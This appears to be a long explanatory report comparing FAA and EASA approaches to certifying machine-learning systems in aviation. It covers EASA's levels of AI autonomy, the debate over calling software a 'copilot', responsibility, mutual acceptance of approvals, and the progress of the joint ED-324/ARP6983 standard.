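| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyzes information with no link to decisions | None |
| 1: assistance | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | 1A: assistance; 1B: cognitive assistance in decision-making |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight | 2A: cooperation; 2B: collaboration |
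| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | 3A: a person can override it; 3B: nobody can |

The Collins function would be Level 1 because it suggests an altitude and the pilot chooses. A system that changed the altitude itself while the pilot supervised would be Level 2. In cooperation, the system helps with the pilot's goal under a fixed division of tasks. In collaboration, the pilot and the system share a goal and can reassign tasks as they work.

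EASA released its first detailed guidance for Level 3 on June 3, 2026, in Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper. This is the last concept paper EASA planned under Roadmap 2.0, and comments closed on August 12. EASA says Level 3 makes possible operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Level 3 is at an earlier stage than Levels 1 and 2, which NPA 2025-07 already covers.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority. It warned against rules that people could read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. On that view, even Level 2 of the scale gives AI too much authority. The FAA, by contrast, accepts in its roadmap that AI may have some control authority over specific flight functions.

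### Can software be a copilot?

One of the FAA's guiding principles is "Avoid Personification". The FAA wants people to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer. It says human-sounding language blurs who is responsible for safe operation. It also says such language misleads pilots about failures, because a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a person would, or try to reason with it.

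The FAA therefore holds that AI can't be a copilot or part of crew resource management, the practice by which flight crew members share work and check each other's decisions. AI can perform autopilot functions. The roadmap also avoids referring to trust in AI, though it quotes national policy on public trust. Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* reports that Avinash Pinto of the research organization MITRE defended the principle at an FAA meeting with industry in July 2024, arguing that designers and maintainers are accountable for how a system performs.

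EASA's vocabulary is almost the reverse of the FAA's and includes "teaming", "collaboration" and "trustworthiness". However, trustworthiness is a property that a developer has to demonstrate, which is different from a pilot's attitude of trust. EASA warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. Both agencies also worry about pilots who treat software as a companion. The FAA tries to prevent this through its choice of words, while EASA asks the applicant about human attachment as part of its ethics assessment.

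Pham explained the FAA's principle to Adams using the example of a car's navigation system. A voice tells the driver to turn left, but the driver decides, and after an accident the driver pays for the damage. The driver cannot shift some of the blame to the GPS by calling it a copilot. Pham called such a system intelligent software, but not an intelligent being that can share responsibility. He said the pilot is still responsible for operating the aircraft, however lifelike the voice.

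This describes Level 1 well, where the system advises and a person acts. It fits Level 2 less well, where the software may turn the wheel. If it turns the wrong way and the driver has half a second to notice, blaming the driver is much less convincing. Pham's example leaves out the FAA's answer in the roadmap, which is that responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer as automation takes over work people used to do.

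EASA's levels do not make software responsible for anything either. EASA asks for a clear and workable human role and says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The two agencies therefore agree that responsibility stays with people and companies, and to that extent the dispute over "copilot" and "teaming" is about vocabulary.

EASA and the FAA differ on whether the relation between human and AI needs its own classification. EASA assigns it a level, which helps determine what an applicant must show. The FAA wants to handle the integration of people and automation under its existing human factors guidance, unless AI adds risks that other automation doesn't have. A company with a Level 2 system would have to explain to EASA what authority the system has, using terms that have no counterpart in the FAA's roadmap.

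At Level 3B, where nobody can override the system, there may be no pilot to hold responsible. The FAA's default is that the designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. EASA's September 2026 paper lists questions that authorities might ask applicants, including who remains responsible under advanced automation, but doesn't answer that question.

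## Cooperation and mutual acceptance of approvals

Pham wants the FAA and other authorities to accept each other's design approvals despite their differences over evidence and ethics. The agencies have had a lot of contact about systems that contain trained models, and a joint standard is in draft, but so far they have no publicly known agreement to accept each other's findings on these systems.

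### What Pham has said about other authorities

In 2024, Adams asked Pham whether the FAA was working with agencies such as EASA or the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Pham replied, "we work with everybody." He said EASA "was very instrumental to help me to understand the problem" when he joined the FAA. Once the FAA had some clear understanding, he reached out to Transport Canada and the UK authority. He also mentioned work in the Asia-Pacific region, including recent contacts with Korea, and occasional contact from the Middle East.

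On September 4, 2024, Pham presented the roadmap to a subcommittee of the FAA's research advisory committee. In the slides, Pham wrote that EASA's "pioneering effort and contribution" in AI, and the industry feedback and experience that followed, had helped inform the FAA roadmap. According to the closing slide, the FAA would work with EASA and other authorities toward mutual acceptance of design approvals.

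That goal has no date or method, and it appears on an FAA slide, not in an agreement that EASA signed. Pham described the contacts with Canada, Britain, Korea and the Middle East as sharing the FAA's understanding, but he mentioned no agreement with any of them.

No new public statement by Pham on this subject is known from 2025 or 2026, but he stayed involved. In August 2025, the committee writing the joint machine learning standard presented its draft at an FAA exchange meeting. On the last slide, SAE International and EUROCAE thanked him for the invitation.

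### What a manufacturer saves

Cooperation between authorities can take four forms, which differ greatly in what they save a manufacturer:

- **Exchange of information:** the authorities tell each other what they have learned. The manufacturer still has to satisfy each of them separately.
- **A common standard:** engineers and officials write down one method. It saves little until both authorities accept it.
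- **Harmonized requirements:** the authorities' requirements or accepted methods are close enough that one set of evidence can serve both, though each may still review it.
- **Mutual acceptance:** one authority recognizes the other's approval, with little or no repeated review.

The cost of approval in both markets is roughly

shared evidence + extra evidence for the FAA + extra evidence for EASA + two reviews

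Harmonization reduces the two middle terms, and mutual acceptance removes most of one review. Exchanging information does not directly change any of the terms, but it may make the other forms of cooperation possible later.

The agencies do harmonize rules in other areas. Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* that in June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its certification rules for commercial airplanes, partly to harmonize them with Europe's.

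### How one authority validates another's approval

The US-EU aviation safety agreement, in force since 2011, allows each side to rely on the other's technical findings. It does not make a US certificate automatically valid in Europe. The second authority has to validate most approvals, which means deciding whether to approve the design for its own territory and how much to check first. In outline:

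1. The manufacturer's home authority certifies the design and passes the application to the other authority.
2. If the design contains nothing that needs special attention, the second authority issues its own approval without a technical review.
3. Otherwise it reviews selected items, such as new technology, unusual means of compliance and points on which the two sets of rules differ.
4. It relies on the home authority for everything else, then issues its own approval.

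A trained model is likely to get a technical review because it is new technology and its developer will probably have used a means of compliance that the home authority agreed to for one project. The agreement provides a procedure for AI systems, but the first ones will benefit from it less than conventional designs do.

The FAA and EASA accept most of each other's equipment authorizations without issuing their own, so equipment can take a shorter route to approval. Collins might benefit, because the issue paper for its altitude recommender applies to several FAA equipment standards. But an equipment authorization does not cover installation in an aircraft, and EASA could ask about the recommender's network at that stage. It is not publicly known how EASA would treat the recommender.

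### The precedent in ordinary software

The European equivalent of DO-178C is ED-12C, published by EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart. A joint committee wrote the text for both. A committee's standard has no legal force of its own, so each authority has to recognize it. The FAA does this in an advisory circular, and EASA does it in a document called an acceptable means of compliance. The FAA recognized DO-178C in July 2013, 19 months after its publication.

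A company can therefore prepare one set of plans, requirements and test results for both authorities. This harmonization also makes validation easier because the second authority's reviewers already know the method. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that the joint machine learning standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, will do the same for trained models.

### ED-324 / ARP6983

EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards body, set up the joint committee in 2019. Its members come from industry, universities and the authorities, including the FAA and EASA. It first published a statement of concerns about existing standards, then a taxonomy.

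ED-324 fills a gap between existing standards by covering the development of the machine learning constituent. Engineers would still use the usual standards for the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C for the code.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but only models that developers train on labeled examples and then freeze. It applies only to IDAL C and D, so a developer can't use it if the safety assessment calls for a higher level. It also leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is studying separately.

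EASA is waiting for the standard because it would give applicants a detailed way to meet EASA's general requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list three conditions EASA has set for recognizing the standard. The right-hand column compares them with the committee's published plans.

| EASA's condition | Position so far |
|---|---|
| The standard must apply to both product certification and air traffic management | The August 2025 draft covers both |
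| It must keep its end-to-end scope for models and constituents | The draft runs from the constituent's requirements to its integration |
| It must reflect a wide range of industry practice, drawn from several use cases and from research and certification projects | Industry commented extensively on the draft, but the companion document on use cases has slipped from mid-2026 to mid-2027 |

Despite its reservation about process evidence, the FAA could recognize the standard and add its own requirements. Applicants could then use most, but not all, of their evidence with more than one regulator.

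The committee has missed its publication dates. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened a public consultation that August, when the publication target was June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a target of the third quarter of 2026 and reports "strong alignment on the technical content" after work on the consultation comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31. It is not publicly known to have been published by early December.

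EASA had worried that the standard would arrive too late for its AI rules, but the rules have also been delayed. EASA cited the draft standard in its first proposal, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported that EASA had not published its responses as of September. EASA could therefore still cite the published standard in its final text if the committee meets its latest target date.

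### Meetings and pledges

The FAA had a small part in EASA's AI Days conference in Cologne on August 27 and 28, 2025. The agenda from EASA (2025) lists a talk on the FAA's AI work by Mazdak Hobbi, the FAA's senior representative to the European Union. Hobbi shared a half-hour slot with Fateh Kaakai of Thales, who spoke for the joint standards committee. Pham is not on the agenda. In its press release, EASA (2025) said the two talks "reinforced the collaborative spirit" between the organizations, but it announced no agreement.

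EASA also held a training session before the conference to update authorities from Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America on its roadmap. This too was an exchange of information, but it could have a lasting effect, because authorities that learn the subject from EASA may go on to use its terms and ask the same questions.

The heads of the FAA and EASA meet at a joint safety conference each year, where they have made broad pledges to cooperate. On June 13, 2024, the FAA (2024) announced that both agencies would "fully leverage" the safety agreement to reduce duplicated work, cooperate earlier on rulemaking, and collaborate more closely on certifying "new and innovative technologies". The pledge does not name AI, but Florian Guillermet, EASA's executive director, gave AI as an example of rapid innovation in an accompanying quotation. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite that sentence, which came from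 Guillermet alone, as evidence that both agencies want to make progress together on AI.

In closing remarks at the 2025 conference, EASA (2025) reported a commitment to build on the agreement and expand cooperation. The agencies have also signed a Declaration of Intent in which, according to Avionews, they agreed to share knowledge on subjects including emerging technologies and to seek regulatory alignment "where possible".

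The pledge of June 18, 2026 is more relevant to an AI applicant, though it doesn't mention AI either. According to the FAA (2026), the agencies promised to streamline approval of advanced aviation technologies, with the aim of harmonizing certification pathways, and to speed up the safe integration of automated flight deck technologies. A trained model could fall under either promise. The agencies' leaders are to meet regularly to review progress, but they set no deadlines or measures.

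At that conference, Ed Bolen, president of the US business aviation association NBAA, asked a panel how the agencies were integrating AI into their own work (NBAA, 2026). Chris Rocheleau of the FAA described uses in areas such as safety data analysis and rulemaking, which are separate from approving AI in aircraft. Rocheleau also called for an aligned approach to speed up the writing of standards for new technologies. Guillermet suggested letting authorities submit mature standards directly to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, without going through ICAO's lengthy procedures. If the FAA and EASA agreed on a standard for machine learning, this route could help spread it to other countries.

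### The case for one process

Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that without a common process, companies would have to duplicate their certification work, and that the cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They work for manufacturers and give no figures, but the Collins project makes the concern credible. If Collins had to spend another year negotiating in Europe, a single advisory function might not be worth the expense.

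US manufacturers make a similar case in the Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*. They want regulators to recognize each other's safety findings, so that a company can design a product in one jurisdiction and sell it everywhere. They also warn that regulators who act alone or too quickly could produce rules that nobody can harmonize later. This concern has some merit, because an agency that has finished its rules has less room to compromise. But while regulators wait, applicants have to negotiate project by project.

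The software precedent supports a common process less strongly than it first appears. DO-178C revised a standard that industry had used for decades, while ED-324 has almost no service experience with trained models to draw on. DO-178C also addresses whether a company developed its software rigorously enough for the harm a failure could cause, which both agencies have the authority to ask.

The EU's AI Act hinders mutual acceptance because it covers fundamental rights, which lie outside the FAA's authority. If the FAA approves a pilot health monitor, for example, it makes no finding about privacy that EASA could accept. Neither agency can change its own legal authority, so more trust between them wouldn't help. The Aerospace Industries Association's solution is to keep bias and discrimination out of aviation safety regulation altogether. That matches the FAA's position, but EASA can't adopt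 it while the AI Act remains in force.

The legal difference rules out a single complete process but still allows a shared technical one. EASA could accept the FAA's safety findings and carry out the ethics-based assessment itself, much as a validating authority already checks the points where the two sets of rules differ.

The disagreement over evidence is probably a bigger obstacle for most avionics. If the FAA approved a model mainly on tests of the finished product, the applicant might not have the training records that EASA wants and couldn't easily recreate them years later. A company that plans to sell in both markets would do better to keep those records from the start, whichever agency it approaches first.

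### Cooperation without a single model

Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest several steps that don't depend on identical rules. The agencies could agree on issue papers or special conditions that both would accept. They could also publish detailed papers on common uses of AI so applicants know what to expect. Companies could build modular machine learning components that can satisfy the stricter authority on each point.

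They also propose joint pilot projects, in which FAA and EASA staff would review the same application together. The reviewers would find out where they interpret a requirement differently, and could agree on acceptance criteria while examining the evidence. No such certification project is publicly known. The closest example is Daedalean's research with EASA on the W-shaped process and its later research with the FAA. But these were separate projects, and neither led to an approval that the other agency could accept.

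A pilot project would be most useful on a function harder than the Collins one. With a runway detector at level C, for example, the agencies would have to decide how much image data is enough and whether tests of the finished model can make up for missing records.

In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA wrote that it was not suggesting "that one regulatory model should be copied unchanged". It thought the region might gain more from common questions, terminology and evidence expectations, and proposed early, non-binding technical exchanges to avoid surprises late in certification. The paper was not addressed to the FAA, but if the FAA and EASA expected the same evidence, a company could prepare it once for both, even if each authority filed it under different headings.

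Common questions are not enough, though. Both agencies already ask whether the training data are complete, but they could still disagree about whether a particular data set passes.

### Three to five years

In 2024, the FAA estimated that harmonized methods at high criticality would take three to five years, which means between July 2027 and July 2029. The early date now looks unachievable because EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information for ED-324 on June 30, 2027, and that standard covers only levels C and D. The committee has said that Issue 2 will add techniques such as reinforcement learning, but its August 2025 presentation did not mention higher levels.

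Even if the committee publishes ED-324 at the end of December 2026, nearly 21 months will have passed since the first ballot ended. Judging roughly by that pace, the committee would have to finish the first ballot on a standard for levels A and B by about October 2027 to publish it by July 2029. For the FAA to also recognize the standard by July 2029, taking 19 months as it did with DO-178C, the ballot would have had to end in early 2026.

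Recognition could come faster this time because EASA cited ED-324 while it was still a draft. The agencies could also agree on a method for a single high-criticality project without waiting for a standard. That would meet the FAA's estimate in a limited sense, but someone would first have to find evidence good enough for level A or B.
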